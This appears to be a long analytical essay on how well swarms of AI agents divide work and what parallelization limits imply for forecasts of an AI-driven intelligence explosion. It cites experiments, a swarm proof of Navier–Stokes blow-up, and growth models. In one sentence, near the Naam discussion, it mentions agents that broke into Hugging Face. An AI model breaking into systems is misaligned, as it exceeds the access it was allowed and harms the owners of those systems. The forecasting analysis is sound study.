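Conflicts can also be accidental. Several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, may edit the same program at once and interfere with each other's changes. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes how engineers avoided this by giving the agents different files or separate working copies of the code. For a research tool that also uses several agents, Anthropic wrote out each agent's role and rules for how many agents to start.

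Epoch AI predicted that training would replace such instructions. Users once had to tell models to think step by step, until developers trained models to do so without being asked. In the same way, agents could learn by trial and error how many helpers to start, how to divide the work and what to do when their changes conflict. One version of premise 3 holds that AIs must learn to cooperate before takeoff can begin. If that is true, they would probably learn in this way. A developer would need to train only one model, since every copy would have the skill.

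Training may also reduce harm between competing agents. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) found that AI sellers in a simulated market undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Without changing the market's rules, the researchers retrained models on episodes of trading, using a score that rewarded them for keeping the market healthy.

### Coordinating by price

Hayek thought prices already let people use dispersed knowledge without collecting it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin buy less of it. They need to know only the price, not whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

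In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built small economies of AI agents on this idea. The agents in each economy used the same model and differed only in their instructions, bids and money. At each step of a problem, the agents whose instructions applied bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acted, paid its bid to the agent that had acted just before it, and received any reward its action earned. An agent could therefore make money without finishing the problem, by leaving it in a state that another agent would pay to continue from.

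Agents also paid rent, and those that went bankrupt disappeared. New agents with corrected instructions took their place, while rich agents produced slightly altered copies of themselves. Each newcomer bid a little more than its rivals in its first auction, so it would get at least one chance to act.

Most of the agents could do only part of a task. In the financial research test, for example, each could use just one of four tools. Qi and colleagues compared these economies with "complete" agents that had every tool and could attempt the whole problem.

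| Task | Economy, average run | Economy, best run | Complete agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| Open-ended science questions | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% |

The economy also designed more efficient computations for an AI chip, with an average score of 39.3 against the complete agent's 43.1 (lower is better). On mathematics, however, only its best run beat the complete agent. When the researchers added an agent with all four tools to the financial economy, it multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. This is some evidence that copies of one model can divide up work usefully even if they differ only in their instructions.

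Prices seem to have been less important than the gradual replacement of agents. The average score on financial research fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, to 33.5% when rich agents couldn't reproduce, and to 26.0% when the system didn't introduce corrected versions of failed agents. The bids also weren't prices in Hayek's sense, because each bid stayed the same after the agent was introduced and couldn't respond to a shortage. Only one agent acted at a time, so the experiment can't show that a market would let many agents work at once without getting in each other's way.

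*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) tests a situation closer to Hayek's problem. Four kinds of publisher each had documents that the others couldn't see, and a sales agent combined what they provided into an answer. A larger model did better than a single agent using a small, cheap one. The market used only the small model but achieved 82% of that improvement, and it cost about a tenth as much as the larger model, including the cost of assessing the answers.

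Markets designed for people don't always suit AIs. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated, with AI traders, classic experiments in which buyers and sellers post offers until they agree on a price. Human traders soon settle near the price at which supply equals demand. The AI traders got there more slowly or not at all, so fewer of the goods went to those who valued them most. *MarketBench* (2026) emphasizes that markets depend on participants judging their own costs, and an agent that doesn't know how likely it is to succeed can't make a sensible bid.

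A swarm with a single goal could still use prices, even though its agents don't want money for themselves. Hayek argued that even one mind in control of everything would need something like prices, because it couldn't reconsider its whole plan each time a small thing changed. In AI research, each team could use the price of computing time to decide whether its next experiment was worth running, without having to meet with all the others. The teams would have little reason to exaggerate the value of their experiments if they really shared a goal. But if they were all copies with the same blind spot, they might all bid too much for the same bad idea.

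## What happens when many AI agents are put on one problem?

Developers can now run thousands of AI agents at once, and they need to know how much each extra agent adds. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated this in *Swarm Scaling*, a short post from September 2026. He treated a swarm as a new way of using more computing on a problem, and compared it with the familiar way of letting one agent think for longer.

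### How much more ten agents do than one

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. Each agent in the swarm therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four wrote at the same time, the swarm could theoretically finish in half the time. In practice it might take longer, because agents sometimes have to wait for each other.

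Ord summarizes the gain in one number, λ, the parallelization exponent. If $N$ agents each write as many tokens as one agent did before, a single agent would have to write

$$N^{\lambda}$$

times as many to match them. With λ = 1, ten agents are worth ten times the tokens, and with λ = 0, the other nine add nothing. In the comparison above, four agents could do a task in half the time, so they were worth two. Since $4^{0.5}=2$, this makes λ 0.5. Ord's general estimate is that ten times as many agents are worth 3 to 5 times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

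The table applies both ends of this range to a task that would take one agent 100 days.

| Agents | Worth this many times one agent's tokens | Time for the task | Tokens used, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 days | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 to 5 | 20 to 32 days | 2 to 3.2 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 | 4 to 10 days | 4 to 10 times |
| 10,000 | 100 to 631 | 4 to 24 hours | 16 to 100 times |

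By these figures, someone with a fixed budget of tokens and no deadline should use one agent. The main reason Ord gives for using a swarm is speed. Ten thousand agents would use at least 16 times as many tokens as one, but they would finish within a day a task that would take one agent more than three months.

Economists call this kind of loss "stepping on toes", because researchers in a crowded field duplicate or obstruct each other's work. Clark observes that swarms seem to behave much like teams of people in this respect. That is a little surprising, since copies of one model can avoid many of the problems people have in coordinating. Perhaps the copies save time on communication but lose it again by all trying the same ideas. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

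The bottom row of the table is much less certain than the others. Clark relays only one measurement, the one with four agents, and several formulas agree about small groups but disagree about large ones. For example, if 15% of a task is serial, Amdahl's law gives ten agents a speedup of 4.3, near the middle of Ord's range, so a test with ten agents couldn't distinguish the two formulas. But for 10,000 agents, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 6.7, while Ord's exponent gives at least 100.

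Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can direct a swarm of its own copies. *The swarm that designs itself*, by Doubleword, which built an open-source version of the system, relays Moonshot's published result that the swarm finished up to 4.5 times as fast as one agent. Moonshot advertises swarms of 100 agents. If it took all 100 to reach this speed, λ was about 0.33, well below Ord's range, but λ would be higher if fewer agents did the work.

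### Equal budgets

Ord's figures imply that a single agent should do better than a team if it is allowed as many tokens as the whole team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026) tested this on questions that require a chain of facts, like the one about the boss of George's friend. It compared single agents with several kinds of team, all given the same total number of thinking tokens, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. The single agents did as well as the teams or better. Teams had done better in many earlier studies, but they had often done more thinking in total.

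The paper explains the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Suppose one agent reads a text $X$ and writes a message $M$ about it to a second agent, who has to find the answer $Y$. Then

$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than the text did, and it will usually reveal less. A single agent that has the whole text in front of it loses nothing this way. But this assumes that the agent makes good use of everything it has read. The paper accordingly predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, or when the team may do more computing.

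Agents often use their context badly on long tasks. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, gives the example of one agent surveying a hundred companies. The agent's context fills up, the system summarizes or discards earlier material to make room, and the agent reasons worse from then on. A hundred agents with one company each would not have this problem. The site calls this a "structural ceiling" on single agents. The mechanism is real, but Moonshot has an interest in that conclusion because it offers agent swarms.

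Moonshot's results partly support this. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Doubleword reports that the swarm raised the score from 60.6% to 78.4%. The swarm therefore improved what the system could solve as well as its speed. But if the swarm also wrote more tokens in total, a single agent allowed the same number might have improved too.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google, MIT and elsewhere, looked at how much the kind of task matters. It tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents, keeping the tools and token budgets the same. In some teams a coordinator handed out work and collected the results, in others the agents talked to each other as equals, and in the rest they worked without contact.

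| Task | Change in performance compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.9% with a coordinator |
| Finding information on the web | +9.2% as equals, +0.2% with a coordinator |
| Planning how to craft items in the game Minecraft | −39% to −70%, depending on the team |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, and neither has to wait. The Minecraft task is harder to divide because each action uses up materials and so changes what the next action can be. When several agents split such a plan, each agent sees only part of it. They have to message each other to fill in the rest, which uses tokens that a single agent would have used for planning.

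The study also found that teams rarely helped on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Even so, swarms may remain useful as models improve, because people will give better models harder tasks, and the problems that matter for takeoff are ones on which a single agent would usually fail.

Organization also affected errors. Agents that had no contact with each other amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator, which could catch some mistakes before they spread. Checking therefore requires some coordination overhead, and a swarm that eliminated it would be faster but wrong more often.

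Counting tokens also exaggerates the cost of a swarm in one respect, because an agent has to keep in memory the text it has already read and written. Epoch AI considers a task with five independent subtasks. An agent that does them in order works on the fifth with the first four still in memory, although it doesn't need them. If each subtask adds one unit of text, the agent works with one unit, then two, and so on up to five, for a total of 15. Five separate agents would work with one unit each, for a total of five. With a hundred subtasks, the totals are 5,050 and 100. This is why Doubleword argues that a swarm can cost less than one agent on "wide" work, such as checking every file in a large program. The swarm might be cheaper to run even if it writes twice as many tokens.

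AI research would benefit from shorter runs. Epoch AI points out that it is hard to improve a model's training data if every change takes several days to test. Models increasingly work on tasks that take them several days, so agents that finish a test task in half the time could give researchers an answer sooner, even if each test cost more.

The comparisons so far use tasks that somebody has already solved. Building large pieces of software is closer to open-ended research, and the results are mixed. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes experiments at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. A swarm built a web browser from scratch that worked as a demonstration but "fell far short of polished software". The company later returned to a task that had given the old swarm trouble, rebuilding the database program SQLite from only its documentation. Large programs have many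 separable parts that must fit together, and adding agents is easier than making their work consistent.

### Tasks as graphs of dependent steps

If the value of a swarm depends on how a task divides, someone who knew the structure of AI research could predict how well a swarm would do it. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, tried to make that prediction with a simulation. The simulated task is to find a good "recipe", a set of choices about how to train a model. Each step tries one variation on an earlier recipe and can begin only when the steps it builds on are complete. The steps form a directed acyclic graph, a network of points connected by arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point.

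A typical graph in the simulation has about 723 steps in 17 layers. The top layer contains only the original recipe. Each step below it varies a recipe from the layer above, and recipes that improved on their predecessors get more variations. Nearly half of the steps also merge changes from other recipes, as a researcher might combine improvements found by different colleagues.

Improvements become rarer with depth. Near the top, about five in six variations improve on the recipe they started from, but only about one in three do in the deepest layer. The time per step also increases with depth, from one unit to ten.

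Chai compares a single agent with several kinds of swarm. In the standard kind, whenever an agent has no more steps ready to begin, a coordinator starts a new agent on a step that is ready. One score is the share of steps completed, which suits a task like checking every file in a program. Another is based on the best recipe found so far, which suits research, where one excellent result can be worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

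With these settings, the times for all 17 layers add up to 93.5 units, and no number of agents can reach the bottom of the graph sooner. One agent would need a little over 3,000 units to do every step, so a swarm can finish the whole graph at most about 33 times as fast. If there were ten thousand agents, most of them would never have a step to do. A larger search with many more variations in each layer could use that many, but only a shorter chain of steps would lower the minimum time.

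Chai fitted parts of the simulation to two real graphs from experiments in which AI searched for better ways to train AI. In one experiment, the AI searched for a better training recipe for a language model, and in the other, for an image generator. The best recipe was 94% of the way down the first graph and 92% of the way down the second. In a graph of 17 layers, that is about 15 steps below the original recipe, and each step could start only after the one before it was finished.

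This is some of the most direct evidence that AI research has a long serial part. But the graph shows only the path this search took, which may be longer than necessary. An agent that always modifies an earlier recipe will find its best ones late, while a more inventive agent might reach the same recipe in three steps. A single agent that guessed right every time could also reach the bottom of the graph about as fast as a swarm. The swarm is faster because it can try many variations at once instead of guessing which will work.

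A swarm could also run several separate searches instead of dividing one. In the simulation, some directions are more promising than others, and about one search in six finds a recipe close to the best that such searches usually produce. At that rate, at least one of four independent searches will succeed about 52% of the time, and at least one of ten about 84%. The searches don't need to communicate until the end. However, the simulation draws the promise of each direction independently. Copies of one model might all choose the same direction, which would make ten searches much less useful.

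### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026, OpenAI used a swarm of agents to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem had been open for about 90 years and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents proved that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI also checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step.

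OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company began on September 1 with all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. People divided the agents into groups of various sizes, and agents could message only their own group. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth while others looked for a case in which it breaks down; a single agent would have had to decide which to try first.

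One of the smaller groups, with nearly 100 agents, solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. It worked on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), and showed that the fluid's motion can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the larger problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize Problems and gave them the Euler result to build on.

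The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from every group and pass them on. One of the groups that received these ideas, which was running about 10,000 agents at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

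So the work included steps that had to happen in order: the Euler problem, the exchange of ideas, and then the proof. The Euler result took 50 hours, which left at most 38 for the agents that used it. OpenAI did not describe how the 10,000 agents in the successful group divided the problem, so we don't know whether they built the proof together or mostly tried different ideas until one worked.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If the successful group of ten thousand agents accounted for all of this, each agent sent around 270 messages in 88 hours, about three an hour. Ten thousand agents form nearly 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one agent, no more than about 5% of the pairs had contact. The agents spent most of their effort thinking separately rather than keeping one another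 up to date, which is how a swarm would avoid the worst delays in Gunther's formula.

OpenAI executives put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost 15 million dollars at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost 6.5 million. But the agents ran on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, so the true cost could be quite different.

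Ord's exponent, λ, gives a rough idea of how long one agent would have taken. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours do as much as one agent working for one to six years. For the Euler problem, 100 agents working for 50 hours do as much as one agent working for three to seven weeks. These estimates assume that one agent could keep making progress for that long without losing track of its work, and it is unclear whether one could.

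OpenAI did not report trying the problem with a single agent or a smaller swarm using the same total number of tokens, so it is unclear how much the size of the swarm contributed. The model was also new and still in training, and OpenAI switched the agents to a better version partway through. People chose the problems, moved agents between them and decided when groups should share ideas.

The researchers had also heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Willison recounts that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems using AI, including OpenAI's. They had a breakthrough in mid-August. When OpenAI contacted them after finishing its own proof, it learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. OpenAI says that neither its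 researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Even so, coordination can't have delayed this swarm by as much as four days, because the agents did all their dividing of work, messaging and sharing of ideas in less time than that. A defender of premise 3 could rightly say that a search for a proof is unusually easy to coordinate, and that progress in AI research is often harder to confirm. But the defender can no longer argue that 10,000 agents are too many to work usefully on one hard problem.

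### Faster work and harder problems

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that swarms of agents do much more than save time. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he distinguishes speed from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. He argues that extra agents can solve many problems sooner, but that their gains on harder ones "often diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate". He finds it hard to imagine even billions of copies of today's models making one breakthrough after another on the hardest problems, unless agents become much better at dividing up those problems.

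Naam plots the gains measured in experiments alongside the gains assumed in models of an intelligence explosion. He scales each curve so that its gain from one to ten agents equals one unit. When he extends the curves to a billion agents, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than those extrapolated from the experiments.

Part of this gap may come from measuring different things. Suppose an agent's test score rises by 10 points whenever it uses ten times as many tokens. If λ is 0.5, using ten times as many agents has the same effect as giving one agent 3.2 times the tokens, which adds 5 points. Ten thousand agents would add 20 points and a billion would add 45. On Naam's scale, the billion agents gain nine units of test score. But they equal one agent with about 31,600 times the tokens, and if the chart measured that instead, the gain would be about 14,600 units. Ord's estimate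 and Naam's diminishing gains could therefore both describe the same swarm.

The right measure depends on the kind of work. If AI progress comes mostly from running and analyzing many experiments of ordinary difficulty, the amount of work done matters most, and Naam's curves are too pessimistic. The curves are closer to the truth if progress depends on conceptual breakthroughs that a single agent almost never makes. Naam leaves open whether swarms can produce such breakthroughs and acknowledges that he would like more experimental data.

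He also reports that, in the ordinary work, OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. Treated as an exponent, this is about 0.1, far below Ord's range. But not all the tokens went to swarms, and generating more tokens doesn't provide more chips to run experiments on. The researchers may also have used AI to choose better experiments, which wouldn't show up in a count. This looks more like evidence that something other than agents was in short supply than that agents got in each other's way.

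The Navier–Stokes proof looks like a counterexample to Naam because it solved a problem that no one had solved for decades, but the agents may only have finished sooner than a single agent would have. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof in 88 hours, and each attempt is independent, then a single attempt would almost certainly fail, but at least one of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. One agent would need a hundred years to make the same 10,000 attempts in order. The swarm only saves time in this example, but it saves so much that, for anyone waiting for the proof, the practical effect is about the same as solving a problem one agent never could.

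In theory, one agent with enough time and memory can solve any problem that a team can, because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that one agent can always imitate a team. But real agents have limited memory, and a team can get around that limit by giving each member its own part of the problem. A team can also include different models, or copies that have learned different things, and one may have an idea that the others would never have had.

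If every copy of an agent has the same blind spot, and solving a problem requires seeing past it, ten thousand copies will fail just as one would. Naam's view is most convincing for problems of this kind. But nobody can recognize them in advance, because after a thousand failures, a problem the copies can't solve looks the same as one they have a one-in-a-million chance of solving on each attempt.

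Naam proposes to test his predictions on newly released data from Anthropic, which he regards as a natural experiment, and he lists things to track that would change his mind. A decisive test would need more control than a natural experiment usually has. Researchers would have to give one model the same unsolved problems in swarms of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, and let each swarm write the same total number of tokens. Naam would be right about speed if the larger swarms only finished sooner, but wrong about intelligence if they solved problems that a single agent could not solve with the full budget and unlimited time.

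Two weeks before Naam's article, Clark wrote about Ord's post and said he expected the returns to rise as developers learn to make agents coordinate. He cited the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which he said achieved more together than the sum of what each could have done alone. That example is weak evidence about λ, because nobody knows how far a single agent with the same total budget would have got.

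The economics writer Noah Smith, who republished Naam's article on his blog, found the argument interesting but wasn't sure how much it mattered while the underlying models were improving so steadily. He may be right. In the imaginary proof search, if a better model raised each agent's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in ten, a single copy of it would be about as likely to succeed as a hundred copies of the old one, and it would need no coordination.

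## How do limits on parallel work change forecasts of takeoff?

When swarms do AI research, each better model they produce can shorten the next round of research. Forecasters use equations from growth economics to estimate whether this loop would keep speeding up, and one number they must supply is how much is lost by working in parallel.

### The growth equation

Several recent forecasts start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Applied to AI, its central equation is

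$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $R$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The parallelization exponent λ has the same role as in Ord's work on swarms. With λ = 0.7, doubling research effort makes progress 62% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, if $A$ doubles and research effort stays the same, the percentage growth rate of $A$ falls to 71% of its earlier value.

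While people do the research, a better $A$ doesn't provide more researchers. But suppose AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$ and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c'A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c'$ is another constant. Each doubling of $A$ now multiplies its growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, because there are more researchers, and divides it by $2^{\beta}$, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If λ is greater than β, growth keeps accelerating and $A$ reaches infinity on a definite date. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite progress. The date marks a point before which something outside the model must intervene.

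If $A$ starts growing at rate $g$, it becomes infinite after $1/(g(\lambda-\beta))$ years. The table uses illustrative values of $g$ = 1 per year and β = 0.5. At that $g$, $A$ would grow 2.7-fold a year if the rate never changed.

| λ | Infinite point | $A$ has grown 1,000-fold | $A$ has grown a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.7 | 5 years | 3.7 years | 4.7 years |
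| 0.6 | 10 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | never | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 0.4 | never | 10.0 years | 29.8 years |

The top row describes research that speeds up in proportion to effort, as if one mind thought faster. A swarm with λ = 0.6 takes more than twice as long to make its software a thousand times as efficient. Premise 3 predicts this delay, which here is three years rather than a few days.

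Whether growth ever becomes infinite matters less for takeoff than it may seem. With λ at 0.6, growth becomes infinite after ten years. Lowering λ to 0.5 prevents that, but delays the thousandfold improvement by only about two years. If that improvement is enough for superintelligence, takeoff happens in both cases.

It might not be enough, because $A$ measures efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that the equation implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Naam raised the same doubt about swarms when he distinguished working faster from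 solving harder problems.

### What past progress can and can't reveal

Researchers have tried to estimate λ and β from history. If $A$ has grown at a steady rate for years, the extra research effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{\text{growth rate of }A}{\text{growth rate of }R}$$

and an explosion requires this ratio to be above 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the ratio exactly on the border. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold, for a ratio of 1.07. Other published estimates that Tadepalli collected are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models.

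Tadepalli's own model adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough to keep them from holding everything else back. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli cautions against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are very uncertain. Efficiency was the tighter condition in 80% of the simulations.

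The ratio λ/β helps forecasters judge whether an explosion would happen, but not when. A history of steady growth fits λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 just as well as λ = 1.4 and β = 1, because both give a ratio of 1.4. But the time the model takes to reach infinity depends on the difference, λ − β. If growth starts at a rate of 1 per year, the model reaches infinity after 5 years in the first case and 2.5 years in the second.

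*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the central estimates of Chan and colleagues as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If $A$ starts out doubling every four and a half months, these values imply that it would become infinite in about 17 months. Li and colleagues use the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. A λ above 1 would also mean that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they get in each other's way. The swarm experiments suggest the opposite, so it would be a mistake to treat this λ as a measurement of how well agents work in parallel.

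### A ceiling on useful researchers

The equation assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests one way this assumption could be wrong. A growing population of AI researchers might divide up the most parallelizable tasks first and be left with the ones that are harder to divide.

Trammell makes a stronger objection. With a constant λ above zero, a company could make technology advance as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. But a robot factory would not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many of today's engineers it brought in with today's tools. The engineers would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulator would let them run many tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

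Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. He argues that useful research effort at any moment is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. He thinks researchers were usually the scarcer of the two in the past. If so, we can learn little from the historical ratios about what happens once researchers are plentiful.

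He distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard forecast is unchanged. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs but is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

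A simpler rule, in which each doubling of $A$ raises the ceiling on useful researchers by a fixed percentage, gives the same three outcomes and shows how sensitive they are to that percentage. Suppose λ is 0.7, β is 0.5, and the ceiling already limits progress at the start. If each doubling of $A$ also doubles the ceiling, the infinite point stays at five years. If the ceiling rises by only 81% per doubling, the infinite point moves to ten years, and if it rises by 64%, growth is only exponential. With a fixed ceiling, a thousandfold improvement would take 61 years.

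Trammell's growth model comes closer than any other to the argument for a slow takeoff. But Trammell concludes only that the ceiling is one factor in whether and when an intelligence explosion happens, not that it will delay one. Part of the ceiling is also unrelated to coordination, because training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, even if a single mind does all the work.

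He also points out that automation could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers. Each AI could develop better judgment about which experiments to run. Unlike human researchers, AIs would presumably not leave to found rival companies, and some economic models suggest this would help a great deal.

### Using λ from swarms

Ord's estimate for swarms, between 0.5 and 0.7, seems to fit this equation, and its definition matches that of $\lambda$ in one respect. If $N$ agents finish a task $N^{\lambda}$ times as fast as one, and AI research is a series of such tasks, then $N$ agents also advance the research $N^{\lambda}$ times as fast.

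The difficulty is that forecasters must also estimate β, and they infer it from past research done by people. Suppose Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07 is right and AI researchers have a λ of 0.6.

| λ for human researchers | Implied β | λ/β once AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.28 (explosion) |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.80 (no explosion) |

The same swarm experiment therefore supports opposite forecasts, depending on whether AIs work in parallel better or worse than human researchers did. Clark thought that swarms behave much like human teams in this respect. If so, the historical ratio would still be about right, and the forecast would remain close to the border.

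The number of agents is a more serious problem. A λ measured on small groups is weak evidence about a population of millions, where Trammell expects the ceiling to matter. The test tasks were also short enough to repeat, and their solutions were already known. In AI research, an agent may have to wait days for an experiment, and the copies may share a blind spot that no ready-made test would expose.

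Inserting the swarm exponent could also make the forecast takeoff too slow, because the equation assumes that developers use all gains in efficiency to run more agents. They could instead run a more capable model or make each agent faster, since a model that needs half as many calculations per token can often generate text faster. Extra speed doesn't cause duplicated work. If efficiency rises tenfold and developers use all of it for speed, the agents think ten times as fast, whereas ten times as many agents with λ = 0.6 get only about four times as much done.

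Trammell proposes a more suitable experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how far each group got in a fixed period. This would show at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The experiment would have to separate the effect of adding agents (λ) from the fact that later improvements are harder to find (β).

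### The time each cycle takes

The growth equation also treats progress as continuous, as though each small improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time".

Ord proves that capability can't become infinite on a definite date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. He retells an old example of Ray Solomonoff's to show how this could happen. Suppose AIs do the work of doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if every doubling took at least a day, only finitely many would fit into any finite period, so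 speed would never become infinite. Li and colleagues likewise find that any fixed delay in the loop prevents capability from becoming infinite on a definite date.

A fixed cycle slows growth noticeably, even well before the point where the continuous version reaches infinity. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 as before, but AIs benefit from their own improvements only once every six months, $A$ takes six years to grow 1,000-fold instead of 3.7. After five years, when $A$ would have been infinite in the continuous version, it has grown about 370-fold.

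Ord thinks generation times will probably stop shrinking. Agents can take just seconds to redesign the software that manages them, but this affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He considers it quite plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over the work from people, then settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off as improvements ran out.

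Coordination takes up only a small part of each cycle at first. If each report takes an hour, a million agents need 40 hours to merge their findings and spread the results, which is about 1% of a six-month cycle. Even twenty such exchanges would add only about a month. But if AIs shortened training to a day, the same 40 hours would become the longest part of the cycle.

So coordination could limit the speed of an intelligence explosion near its end, when everything else has become fast, but by then the system might already be superintelligent. If agents needed only a minute per report, the 40 hours would also fall to 40 minutes.

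### Chips as a bottleneck

Many economists and forecasters worry more about chips than about coordination. AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training or running a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If efficient software makes AI researchers plentiful while the number of chips stays fixed, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

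Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and chips, so that doubling either one multiplies effort by $\sqrt{2}$. Fixing the number of chips then effectively halves λ. In the example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent falls to 0.35, growth is no longer explosive, and a thousandfold improvement takes 12 years instead of 3.7. This delay is longer than most of the coordination losses in the first table would cause. A single mind would face it too, because it also needs chips for its experiments.

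How severe the bottleneck is depends on how well researchers can substitute for chips. Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But if every idea needs a test on a nearly full-sized model, extra researchers are almost useless without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure this substitution from companies' spending was inconclusive. It also isn't clear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the same chips can run fewer experiments each year.

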